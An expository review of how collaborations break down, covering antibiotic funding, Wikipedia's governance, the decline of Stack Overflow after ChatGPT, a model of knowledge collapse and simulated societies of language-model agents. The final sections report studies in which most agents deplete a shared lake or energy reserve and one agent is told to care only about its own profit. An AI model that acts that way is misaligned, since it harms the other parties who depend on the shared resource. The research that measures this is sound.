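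Part of the difficulty is that the participants' jobs conflict. Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that resistance to it develops slowly, but its maker earns money only when they prescribe it. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

Since 2022, England's health service has paid a fixed yearly fee for each of two antibiotics, so the companies earn money even when doctors prescribe the drugs sparingly. But one country's fees can't pay for developing a new drug, and each country would rather have the others pay, which creates a social dilemma. Governments agree that the world needs new antibiotics but disagree about who should pay for them, so it isn't obvious that their values are aligned.

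This case also differs from the other three because the collaboration never got going, so it can't break down in the ordinary sense. The remedy may be to persuade a few countries to begin.

### Wikipedia's change of method

Wikipedia is the hardest case to classify. DeDeo and colleagues treat its history as a reboot without a collapse, in which editors replaced improvised coordination with a bureaucracy while the encyclopedia kept growing.

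When Wikipedia started in January 2001, a few enthusiasts settled disagreements by talking. One of their first rules was to ignore any rule that kept them from improving the encyclopedia. Settling disagreements by talking became harder as thousands of strangers joined. By early 2004 Wikipedia had a committee to judge disputes, and later that year editors adopted a rule against undoing other people's work on a page more than three times in a day.

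In 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler found that his Wikipedia biography had for four months falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations. The English edition then stopped unregistered visitors from creating articles. Volunteers also wrote programs that found and removed vandalism, often within seconds.

Aniket Kittur and three colleagues found that the share of Wikipedia edits made to articles themselves fell from more than 90% in 2001 to about 70% by mid-2006, as more edits went into discussion, rules and other coordination. In 2016 Bradi Heaberlin and DeDeo traced fifteen years of Wikipedia's written norms and found that those of the earliest users, such as neutrality and assuming good faith, still dominated. This supports the idea of a reboot without a collapse, since the editors kept their central values while changing how they worked together.

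Conflict among Wikipedia editors persisted, though. Yasseri (2025), in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, describes an analysis of about 4.7 million reverts (edits that restore an earlier version of a page) in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2011. Experienced editors often reverted the same less experienced editor several times in quick succession. Editors who took revenge on each other tended to have similar levels of experience. Sometimes a third editor, usually far more experienced than either, stepped in to defend the one under attack.

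Yasseri and his colleagues also built a model of how such conflicts end. Each editor has an opinion between 0 and 1. When two editors meet, their opinions move closer together if the difference between them is within a set tolerance. Otherwise, the editors ignore each other. With a tolerance of 0.2, for example, editors at 0.4 and 0.5 would move closer, but editors at 0.2 and 0.8 would not. A population with low tolerance splits into camps that never reconcile.

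The researchers then added an article with its own position. An editor changes the article if it is too far from her opinion, and otherwise shifts her opinion towards it. Editors who would never listen to each other now influence each other through the text. In the simulations, everyone eventually agreed, though not necessarily on the average opinion or on the truth. Banning editors with extreme views delayed agreement.

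This peace depends on the same editors staying. When the researchers kept replacing some of them with newcomers whose opinions were random, conflict over certain articles continued indefinitely. Fewer newcomers meant less conflict, and Yasseri notes that freezing a disputed article has this effect.

That result makes the loss of newcomers on the real Wikipedia harder to dismiss. The number of active editors on the English edition fell by roughly 39%, from a peak of more than 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 in the summer of 2013. Bongwon Suh and three colleagues reported in 2009 that other editors undid about a quarter of the edits by people who made only one edit a month, up from a tenth in 2003.

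Some decline was probably inevitable, because by 2007 volunteers had already written most of Wikipedia's easy articles. But in 2013 Aaron Halfaker and three colleagues found that the share of newcomers acting in good faith had held steady, while more of those newcomers had their first contributions rejected and fewer stayed. They blamed the quality controls, including the automated tools, and found that newer editors had less and less chance of changing the rules.

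In 2014, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill looked for a similar concentration of power in 683 wikis other than Wikipedia. As a wiki gained members, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, and existing administrators undid more of the work of other experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill concluded that growing wikis tended towards oligarchy, as the sociologist Robert Michels had claimed about political parties a century earlier. A 2018 study of several hundred wikis also supported Halfaker's account of lost newcomers.

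So the reorganisation saved the encyclopedia but probably drove away many potential editors. The number of editors levelled off in the following years, and the English edition passed six million articles in 2020, so "collapse" would be the wrong word. But "reboot" is too positive if conflict fell partly because newcomers were kept out. Verschure warns more generally that once a collaboration succeeds, it tends to move from exploring to exploiting what it has found, and bureaucracy can then stifle it.

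### The Franklin Gap

A group can also keep going because its members have never asked each other exactly what they mean. DeDeo and colleagues call one version of this the Franklin Gap, an ambiguity that protects a collaboration at first and later lets someone take it over.

The founders of a cooperative shop might promise to sell "good food", some meaning organic food and others meaning food that poor families can afford. They would never open the shop if they insisted on a definition, but without one, both groups stack the shelves unpaid for years. Then a new manager announces that good food is whatever sells best. Nobody can point to a rule she has broken, and she now has the use of a building, loyal customers and thirty volunteers.

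Something like this happened on the Croatian Wikipedia. Each language edition largely governs itself and decides how to apply broad principles such as neutrality, which helps small communities adapt the rules to their circumstances. But for most of the 2010s, a small group of administrators used this freedom to block opponents and promote a far-right version of Croatian history. They controlled the regular procedures that could have removed them, so it took outside intervention to break their hold in 2020.

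Clear terms do not fully protect a collaboration, however, because the power to enforce them can matter more than their wording. In the Forum's volume, the historian Chris Nierstrasz describes how the Dutch East India Company and Asian rulers wrote down their agreements in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. According to the Strüngmann Forum's summary of his chapter, neither side would have named Dutch domination as the aim at the start. Trade made them dependent on each other, and eventually the company became strong enough to choose its partners and dictate terms. It then used the written agreements to justify what it did.

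DeDeo and colleagues recommend that policy makers conduct an "alignment review". Before changing a policy, a government would ask how the change might affect the values and actions of a society's existing collaborations. For instance, a ministry that planned to give herders private land would ask what the herders want the land for and whether one family's fence would force the next family to build one.

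These are sensible questions that officials often forget to ask, though officials could also answer them wrongly. The Haifa day-care centres, for example, might have considered what a fine would mean to parents and still expected it to work. A review would be safer if a small trial followed it.

### How much alignment a group needs

Freire and colleagues were the Forum group that questioned whether collaborators with suitable rules and roles also need matching goals. For example, a buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one, but both can be satisfied in a good market.

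In a Strüngmann Forum interview, the physicist Sijbrand de Jong compared large particle physics experiments to "cage fights" in which the parties are "condemned to one another". The Paris Agreement binds governments more loosely, but it too lets them take part without agreeing on what is fair.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Verschure reads the chapter on breakdown as a challenge to the belief that successful collaboration needs perfect alignment. That leaves open how much misalignment a collaboration can tolerate, and Freire's group gives a reason to think this depends on the collaboration's rules. The same governments were too misaligned to collaborate under Kyoto's rules but aligned enough to do so under the Paris rules. If tolerance does depend on the rules, nobody can tell from members' values alone whether a collaboration will break down, and changing the rules may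 be easier than changing what people want.

Freire and colleagues also warn against looking for one design that suits every task. Even the layout of a meeting room can affect how a group works. Without a single design to test, their position is hard to test too, because a defender can blame any failure on the wrong rules.

### Can the taxonomy be wrong?

Published reaction to the book has been friendly. *The Collaborative Condition* (2025), a review from the California Institute of Technology, calls the book timely and wide-ranging, and emphasises its argument that different kinds of collaboration share certain structures. This praise doesn't establish that the book's account of breakdown is correct.

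The central thesis may be true by definition. If collaboration means that people pursue compatible goals and fit their actions together, then its end must involve a failure of one or the other. A hidden-profile group that chooses the wrong candidate doesn't refute the thesis, because its members may go on working together. A better counterexample would be a research team that loses its funding and disbands while its members still agree about everything. Replying that they no longer act together would make "misaligned actions" another name for the breakdown it is supposed to explain.

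The cases are also hard to classify. The end of the kapu system can look like a failure of actions or of values, depending on whether one focuses on the feast or the war. The category for antibiotic resistance depends on whether "the goal" includes paying for it. Because the two kinds of misalignment cause each other, a researcher who knows how a case ended can usually find both.

The kind of misalignment also doesn't predict the outcome. The Beatles and the Kyoto Protocol both suffered from misaligned values, but the Beatles ended in collapse and the Kyoto Protocol in a new agreement. Perhaps the outcome depends on whether the parties have an alternative to working together, as musicians do when they can record alone and countries that share a climate do not. The group chose its examples to illustrate the four outcomes, so their fit is not evidence that other cases would fit.

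Another chapter of the volume comes closer to a testable claim. The economist Eric Beinhocker argues that large-scale collaboration depends on whether people think their social contract is fair, and he divides fairness into nine parts, including security, reciprocity and a sense of progress. He applies these to the decline of political collaboration in the United States from the mid-1970s to the 2010s. One country's history can't confirm the theory, but surveys could measure perceived fairness in many places before anyone knows where collaboration will break down. In the scheme of DeDeo and colleagues, unfairness would be one of the earlier causes.

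The thesis of the 2022 synthesis needs a similar test. Researchers could follow 200 new partnerships, ask the members each month what they want, and record how often their work fails to fit together. Two people who don't know how the partnerships turned out would then classify each partnership's troubles as problems of values or of actions. If the two often disagree, the distinction is too vague to use. If they usually agree, researchers could check whether the classifications predict breakups more accurately than asking the members whether they expect to be together in a year.

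## Generative AI and the decline of shared knowledge, from 2022

Wikipedia's own rules drove away many newcomers after 2007. Sites that collect knowledge have since faced a different problem, because people can now get answers without visiting them. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Someone who asks it how to fix a fault may get a good answer in seconds, but nobody else can read that answer.

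### Stack Overflow since ChatGPT

Programmers have asked and answered each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's effect on the site by comparing the number of weekly posts there from January 2022 to May 2023 with the numbers on four similar sites. Two of these were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. The other two were mathematics forums, and early ChatGPT was bad at mathematics.

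The comparison removes the effects of events that change posting on all the sites, such as holidays. For example, if posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 7% elsewhere, Stack Overflow would have about 25% fewer posts than expected. The researchers found that the shortfall averaged 15% over the first six months and had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The true effect was probably larger, since some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too.

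The 25% fall covers questions and answers together, though later accounts often describe it as a fall in questions. For questions alone, the average shortfall was about 10%, with weak evidence, so answers must have fallen more. Using a different method, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* that posts fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

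The decline has continued. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2025 the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 questions for December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports that the monthly total fell from a peak of 207,000 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. Counts for a single recent month are approximate because the site deletes some questions after people post them.

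### What else could explain the decline

New questions on Stack Overflow peaked in 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* and Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* both point out. Strict moderation probably contributed to the decline. Volunteers closed many questions as duplicates or off topic, and in 2018 the company admitted that newcomers often found the site unwelcoming. A site that has already answered most common questions also needs fewer new ones.

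These causes can explain a slow decline, but not the sudden drop at the end of 2022. The site lost about 7,000 weekly posts per year between 2016 and 2022, then about 20,000 in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, almost three years' worth at the old rate. Strict moderation also doesn't explain why posts fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which were the most common in ChatGPT's training data. Han and colleagues found the same pattern across their 30 languages, though the size of a language's archive explained only 23% of the variation.

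The causes of the decline are harder to separate after mid-2023. Good language models became available in Russia and China, and models improved at mathematics, so the four comparison sites no longer served as a baseline. The 80% figure therefore compares Stack Overflow only with its own past. In June 2023 many of the site's volunteer moderators also went on strike over its policy on AI-written posts. People have less reason to stay on an emptier site, so part of the later decline may be a delayed result of the earlier one.

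### Were the lost questions worth having?

Readers' votes suggest that ChatGPT replaced questions other people needed, which does more harm than replacing bad ones. In a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the share of questions with more votes against than for stayed flat, but it should have fallen if ChatGPT were mainly replacing bad questions. The study also found that posts by complete newcomers fell by about 8% relative to the comparison sites, those by experts with more than 100 earlier posts by about 15%, and those by everyone in between by just over a fifth. Burtch and colleagues, by contrast, found a sharp fall among newcomers.

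The mix of questions has changed much more over three years. Han and colleagues used a language model to sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a similar finding by Gallea, that newer questions are more complex and better documented.

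The number of advanced questions may have fallen even though their share rose. Of every 100 Python questions, 15 used to be advanced. If the number of Python questions also fell by 80%, there are now 20 for every 100 before, and about 11 of those are advanced. On this estimate, the site has lost about 90% of its basic Python questions and more than a quarter of its advanced ones.

The difficulty ratings are also rough. Four people rated 324 questions to provide a standard for the language model, and all four agreed on only 124. A mechanical measure, which counts the branches and loops in posted code, rose only 4.9% above its trend across 13 languages.

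Han and colleagues conclude that the decline in basic questions was almost entirely in topics with a large archive, where AI has the most material to learn from, but their figures don't clearly support this. The trend in the share of basic questions shifted downwards by 0.13 percentage points per week in those topics and by 0.11 in topics with small archives. The second figure could be due to chance, because topics with small archives have few questions, but that doesn't show that the two kinds of topic differ.

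The effect of losing basic questions probably depends on their subject. Nobody loses much if people stop asking how to sort a list, because the archive already has answers. But it has none about a fault in a program that came out last month, so a basic question about that fault could help thousands of people.

People may also be reasoning as much as before in places that researchers can't see. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that the figures fit either a loss of shared knowledge or a move to private chats and company websites. A programmer without access to those places can't use the knowledge in either case, but if it has only moved, somebody could still publish it.

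### Wikipedia since ChatGPT

In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked whether ChatGPT draws people away from the Wikipedia articles it can best replace. They took 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020 and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, write an article under each title. They divided the real articles into those that resembled the model's version and those that didn't. For each group, they compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after.

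Among articles up to six months old, those that resembled ChatGPT's version lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance. Older articles showed no clear effect on edits.

The loss of views is only relative, because views of the similar articles hardly changed while views of the dissimilar ones rose. ChatGPT may have kept the similar articles from sharing in a general rise, or something else may have made the dissimilar ones more popular. The test is also odd, because the model's training data ended in September 2021, before most of these new articles existed. Lyu and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no significant fall in Wikipedia's overall activity.

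Wikipedia does seem to have lost readers since then. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported about 8% fewer human page views than a year earlier. It blamed search engines that answer questions directly and younger people's preference for social video. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, but the evidence that AI has reduced editing on Wikipedia is much weaker than the evidence that it has reduced activity on Stack Overflow.

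### A model of knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model where such a decline could end. Daron Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for work on institutions. The model is purely theoretical, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed.

It starts from two kinds of knowledge, such as a doctor's general knowledge of medicine and her specific knowledge of a patient. The two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a treatment works only if the doctor is right about both. If she is right about medicine 90% of the time, being right about the patient 10 percentage points more often cures nine more patients in a hundred. If she is right about medicine only half the time, the same improvement cures five more.

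People learn both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer tracks down a rare fault to repair her own system, but she also learns something about the software that would help others. Her contribution to the community is too small to affect her own future work, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to try. General knowledge is therefore a by-product of effort that people make for private reasons.

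AI advice replaces part of that effort. The model's measure of knowledge is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors, and an estimate counts as right if it is off by less than one unit. People with a precision of 1 are right 68% of the time, rising to 84% at 2, about 95% at 4 and about 97% at 5. Suppose an evening of study adds 1 to the precision of what someone knows about her own case. If she starts from 1, she gains 16 percentage points. If AI advice has already brought her to 4, she gains only 2, so she may well skip the study, and the community then loses whatever she would have taught it.

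The stock of general knowledge then changes according to

X(t+1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (X(t) + λIe)],

where X is the precision of general knowledge, Σ² is how fast the world changes, λ is how much effort teaches the community, I is the size of the group that shares what it learns, and e is effort per person. New contributions, λIe, add to the precision. Then the world changes, which adds Σ² to the variance and makes some of the knowledge out of date.

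Let Σ² be 0.1. If contributions and the stock are both 5, the next stock is 1 / (0.1 + 1/10), which is 5 again. The table shows what happens if contributions stay at 5, halve or stop.

| Contributions (λIe) | Start | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Halve to 2.5 | 5 | 4.29 | 4.04 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Stop | 5 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

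Halving people's contributions lowers the stock of shared knowledge by only about a fifth, because a smaller stock loses less when the world changes. But the share of wrong general estimates nearly doubles, from 2.5% to 4.8%.

### The tipping point

The table holds contributions fixed after the first change. In the model they would fall further, because knowing more about one's own case is worth less when general knowledge is poor, so the decline may not correct itself. In Rogers' paradox, by contrast, a shortage of learners makes learning more attractive.

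The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its private return falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 6, a 20% lower return leaves only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the effort. The next table uses this example to compare the contributions needed to keep the stock at a given level with the contributions people would make. The comparison leaves out how people's own effort changes the value of further effort.

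| Stock (X) | Contributions needed | Made without AI | Made if AI cuts the return by 20% | Made if AI cuts it by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.09 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.590 | 0.155 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | 0.0041 | 0.0099 | 0.0026 | 0.0018 |

Without AI, the stock of general knowledge stays at 5. With the 20% cut, people contribute too little to maintain a stock of 5 but slightly more than enough to maintain one of 2, so it settles at about 2.2. If a war or a lost archive then pushed it below a tipping point of about 0.4, people would contribute too little to rebuild it, and it would shrink towards zero. Without AI, the tipping point would be only about 0.07, so AI also makes the community more fragile. With the 25% cut, people contribute too little to maintain a stock of any size, so general knowledge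 disappears whatever its starting level, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete collapse.

A self-sustaining collapse is possible only if the elasticity is above 4. This threshold comes from what happens when very little knowledge is left. If the stock then falls to a hundredth of its size, the contributions needed to maintain it fall to about a ten-thousandth. The chance of being right about general matters falls to about a tenth, and so does the return to effort. With an elasticity of 4, effort also falls to a ten-thousandth, which is just enough to maintain the smaller stock. With a higher elasticity, effort falls further and the stock keeps shrinking, while with a lower one, effort falls less and the stock can recover.

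Nobody has measured this elasticity for learning. Most studies of individual workers find that hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1, so one above 4 would be very high for working hours. But looking something up in a chatbot instead of working it out is much easier than changing jobs or hours, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Doctors have to complete years of training whatever their software can do, which should keep their elasticity low.

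### Why better AI can leave people worse off

At first everyone gains from better advice. Suppose people in the example are right about their own cases 80% of the time without AI. Advice that cuts the return to effort by 20% raises this to about 83.5%. If a decision succeeds only when both kinds of knowledge are right, the success rate first rises from 78% to 81%, then falls to 72% as general knowledge declines to its new level. Slightly better advice, which made people right about their own cases 84.4% of the time, would cut the return by 25%, and eventually no decisions would succeed. These figures don't count the effort people save.

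In the full model, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to some point and then falls, though that point may be zero. Each improvement in advice adds less than the one before, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm. Welfare eventually falls even when the elasticity is below 4, where the stock of general knowledge shrinks as AI improves but never vanishes at any finite level of accuracy.

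This result depends heavily on the assumptions that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge and that AI supplies only specific knowledge. The first assumption fits a tax adviser, who is no use if they know a client's affairs but have forgotten the tax code. However, current chatbots can also explain the tax code, which is general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people could already get general knowledge from books and the internet, and that AI therefore adds little to it.

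### The proposed remedy

Because accurate AI advice discourages learning, Acemoglu and colleagues consider adding random errors to it. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from Acemoglu's research centre, describes a two-phase policy. A temporary ban on AI advice would let general knowledge recover, and a permanent cap would then hold accuracy at the best level. The ban works only if general knowledge is still above the tipping point that applies without AI.

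The cap would leave little room for error. For very large groups in which collapse is possible, the best accuracy is at least 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse, so a regulator who set the cap 25% too high would cause shared knowledge to collapse completely. It is also hard to see how a developer could make a model vague about a patient but reliable about medicine, and vague advice would harm current patients to benefit later ones.

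Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit or check that others kept it. They think rules for single professions are more realistic, but they prefer the model's other remedy, sharing human knowledge more effectively, which means a larger I in the formula. Better sharing always raises welfare in the model and doesn't require anyone to make AI worse. For instance, a company could ask programmers for permission to publish the solutions they reach in private chats.

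But more sharing can't offset increasingly accurate advice indefinitely. In very large groups, the accuracy that causes collapse rises only with the logarithm of the group's size, so each doubling raises it by the same amount.

### People whose job is to keep knowledge

Everyone in the model is the same and learns only for private reasons. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that human societies have always included people who work mainly to preserve and pass on what others need. She cites Kristen Hawkes's finding that about a third of women in hunter-gatherer societies are past childbearing age and still productive. Robbins compares them with senior practitioners in medicine, law and engineering, whose efforts don't depend on having a next case of their own to solve.

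Such people keep contributing when everyone else stops. If they supplied 0.5 in the example, a tenth of the original total, the stock would settle at 2 even if nobody else contributed. General estimates would then be right 84% of the time, down from 97%. A small group of them can therefore prevent a collapse, but not a serious decline.

Robbins proposes that senior experts check AI answers over long periods and use the errors they find to improve standards and training data. He assumes that these experts will keep contributing no matter what AI can do. On Stack Overflow, experts also posted less after ChatGPT's release, and they cut their answers more than their questions. They were volunteers, so people paid for this work may be more likely to continue. Even so, today's senior practitioners learned as juniors, and a profession whose beginners no longer learn will run out of senior practitioners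 in a few decades.

### AI that adds to general knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi consider the model's weakest point to be its assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists many structures they didn't have before.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension, where AI produces a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period. It works like Robbins's keepers. If people's contributions halved to 2.5 and AI added another 2.5, the stock would stay at 5. More accurate advice would still reduce human effort and lower the stock, but never to zero. They expect AI to produce real knowledge mainly where a computer can check the result, as in games and mathematical proofs. Finding out whether a drug helps patients still requires a trial.

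It is still disputed whether AI's contribution grows as its advice improves. In the extension, that contribution stays fixed, so better advice always lowers the stock. If the same advances that improve advice also produce more discoveries, as Kallel and El Louadi suggest, the stock could rise instead.

AI could also help people share what they learn. If programmers made half the effort but an assistant turned each fix into a clear public note, λ might double and contributions would stay at 5. In another extension, AI improves the pooling of knowledge as its advice becomes more accurate. With an elasticity of 6, general knowledge would still shrink towards zero unless pooling improved about twentyfold for each unit of precision that AI adds.

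### What would count against the theory

Kallel and El Louadi's other objections are less specific. They say the model counts the knowledge people lose but leaves out new skills, such as judging what a machine has written. It may therefore overstate the loss, but they don't say how much these skills are worth. They also recall that Socrates feared writing would ruin memory, and that similar fears about printing proved wrong. These precedents justify some initial doubt, though they concede that AI differs from a book because it can draw conclusions as well as store them.

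Kallel and El Louadi's most useful proposal is to measure how people react as AI assistants reach different firms at different times. Researchers should measure what people contribute publicly, and would have to count those who contribute less separately from those who stop. But Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, while the critical value of 4 applies to the response of effort to its return, so the two can't be compared directly.

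The theory also predicts that AI advice should eventually get worse where people stop contributing, because it depends on the same general knowledge. Programming hasn't fit this prediction so far. AI became much better at it during the same years that people largely stopped posting on Stack Overflow. But AI could also learn from other sources, including code that a computer can test, and the old Stack Overflow archive may stay useful for some time. If AI advice about new software is still improving in ten years without much public discussion among programmers, the theory will be hard to defend for that field.

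### Narrower knowledge and circular learning

Andrew Peterson had used the term "knowledge collapse" earlier, in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025), to mean a loss of variety. Language models tend to produce what is common in their training data and leave out what is rare. Suppose 10% of useful remedies are rare, but a chatbot recommends a rare one only 2% of the time. If half of all new advice comes from the chatbot, rare remedies make up 6% of new advice instead of 10%. In Peterson's main simulation, making AI-assisted content 20% cheaper left the public's beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth.

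In Peterson's account, people may read and write as much as ever, so counting posts would not reveal the problem. His remedy is also different. People could look for rare ideas outside AI if they knew what they were missing, but making AI less accurate would not bring those ideas back.

A chatbot can also distort what a community believes by learning from people it has already influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI aggregator to a standard model in which people repeatedly move their opinions towards those of others. The aggregator trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Some ways of weighting people's beliefs reliably improve what they learn across a wide range of conditions, but only if the aggregator updates slowly enough.

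A likely reason is that the system counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose one engineer wrongly believes that a bridge can carry 50 tonnes, and the chatbot passes this on to nine others. If it then retrains on all ten opinions, it treats them as independent, though only one engineer made a calculation. Informational cascades similarly hide how little evidence there is.

In the aggregator model, several local systems, each trained on one community or topic, improve learning in every environment the model covers. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject. A hospital whose assistant learns from local cases may therefore have knowledge that a worldwide assistant would lose by averaging across hospitals.

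Model collapse differs from knowledge collapse in that it happens to AI systems and doesn't require people to learn any less. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of language models on text that earlier models had written. Rare features of the original text disappeared first, and the output eventually became badly distorted. If a phrase appears in one of every thousand texts, for example, a sample of a thousand texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the phrase, and if it doesn't, the next model can't learn it either.

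Developers can limit model collapse by keeping human text in the training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models stayed stable when new artificial text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. An archive of human text from 2022 will preserve rare phrases, but it can't supply knowledge that people worked out later, such as fixes for software released in 2026.

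## Societies of language-model agents, from 2023

The agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard had to learn from experience that apples can run out. Language models have been trained on text about overfishing, Hardin's pasture and probably Ostrom's villages, so one might hope that a group of them would look after a shared resource without further training.

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 language-model agents in a small simulated town. The agents made plans, remembered conversations and passed on invitations to a party, but none had to give up anything for the others. Researchers soon built societies in which agents could ruin a shared resource.

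### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known of these societies. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and reveals them, and then the agents can talk freely. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging either greed or restraint.

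If five agents take 10 tons each, the remaining 50 tons double, restoring the stock to 100. If they take 15 each, the remaining 25 tons grow to only 50, and the agents take all of it in the second month. Smaller excesses also do a lot of damage.

| Each agent tries to take | Stock at the start of months 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Lake runs out in | Each agent's total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, 100 | never | 120 tons |
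| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30 | month 4 | 39 tons |
| 12 tons | 100, 80, 40, 0 | month 3 | 32 tons |
| 15 tons | 100, 50, 0, 0 | month 2 | 25 tons |
| 20 tons | 100, 0, 0, 0 | month 1 | 20 tons |

If just one agent takes 11 tons a month and the others keep to 10, the lake runs out in the sixth month, because the shortfall more than doubles every month. The greedy agent catches a little over 60 tons instead of 120. A selfish agent that looked ahead would therefore hold back too, at least until the last months, unless it expected the others to compensate by catching less.

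Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five each on the lake, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. The most successful model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results failed in every run, and most of these usually used up the stock in the first month. All of these models are old by 2026 standards.

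Agents overused the resource less when they could talk, and 62% of what they wrote to each other was negotiation. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, which supports this conclusion. But *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which also states the largest amount that agents can take without shrinking the stock. That number may have helped the agents more than considering what would happen if everyone acted alike.

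The researchers also added a newcomer, told to care only about its own profit, to four GPT-4o agents that had been fishing together for three months. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, which could easily be chance. The average catch fell by almost half, which is harder to dismiss as chance. In one of the better runs, the four agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

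### Newer models and a shared battery

Researchers have kept building on GovSim. In September 2026, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* used its commons to study self-government. The later games have different rules, so it is hard to tell whether newer models do better.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its original size. In the version where all four have equal power, GPT-5 and o3, both OpenAI models from 2025, kept the pool going for twelve rounds in all five runs. GPT-4o did too, although it had failed in nearly half of its GovSim runs, so Borah's game must be easier, and the newer models' success in it doesn't show progress. An agent that takes $3 from Borah's pool earns 1 point but loses 0.75, because everyone also earns points for what is left. In GovSim,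 a fish left in the lake earns nothing until somebody catches it.

Other new models did badly when restraint was more expensive. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave each of four agents an electricity supply to manage, with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using their own batteries, the four together still need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night, which they can draw from a shared reserve. The reserve refills each day by

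r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the amount stored, K is the capacity (60 kWh when the reserve is in good condition) and r is the rate of renewal. It refills fastest when half full, at r × K/4. The researchers varied r so that this peak was above, equal to or below the 11 kWh the agents needed. The table shows how far the reserve was below the half-full level on average, where 0 means never below it and 1 means always empty.

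| Peak refill per day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

At the lowest rate, the reserve was practically empty within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. The decline starts slowly. If the agents drew 11 kWh every night and the reserve didn't wear out, it would fall from 30 kWh to 28 after one round and 22 after four, then run out in the tenth.

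The agents could have prevented this by switching off some of their own consumption or putting more of their daytime surplus into the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it about as fast as Grok did if they valued each round at 90%. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the loss. The agents behaved as if they cared too little about their own future, though they may equally have misunderstood how the reserve refills.

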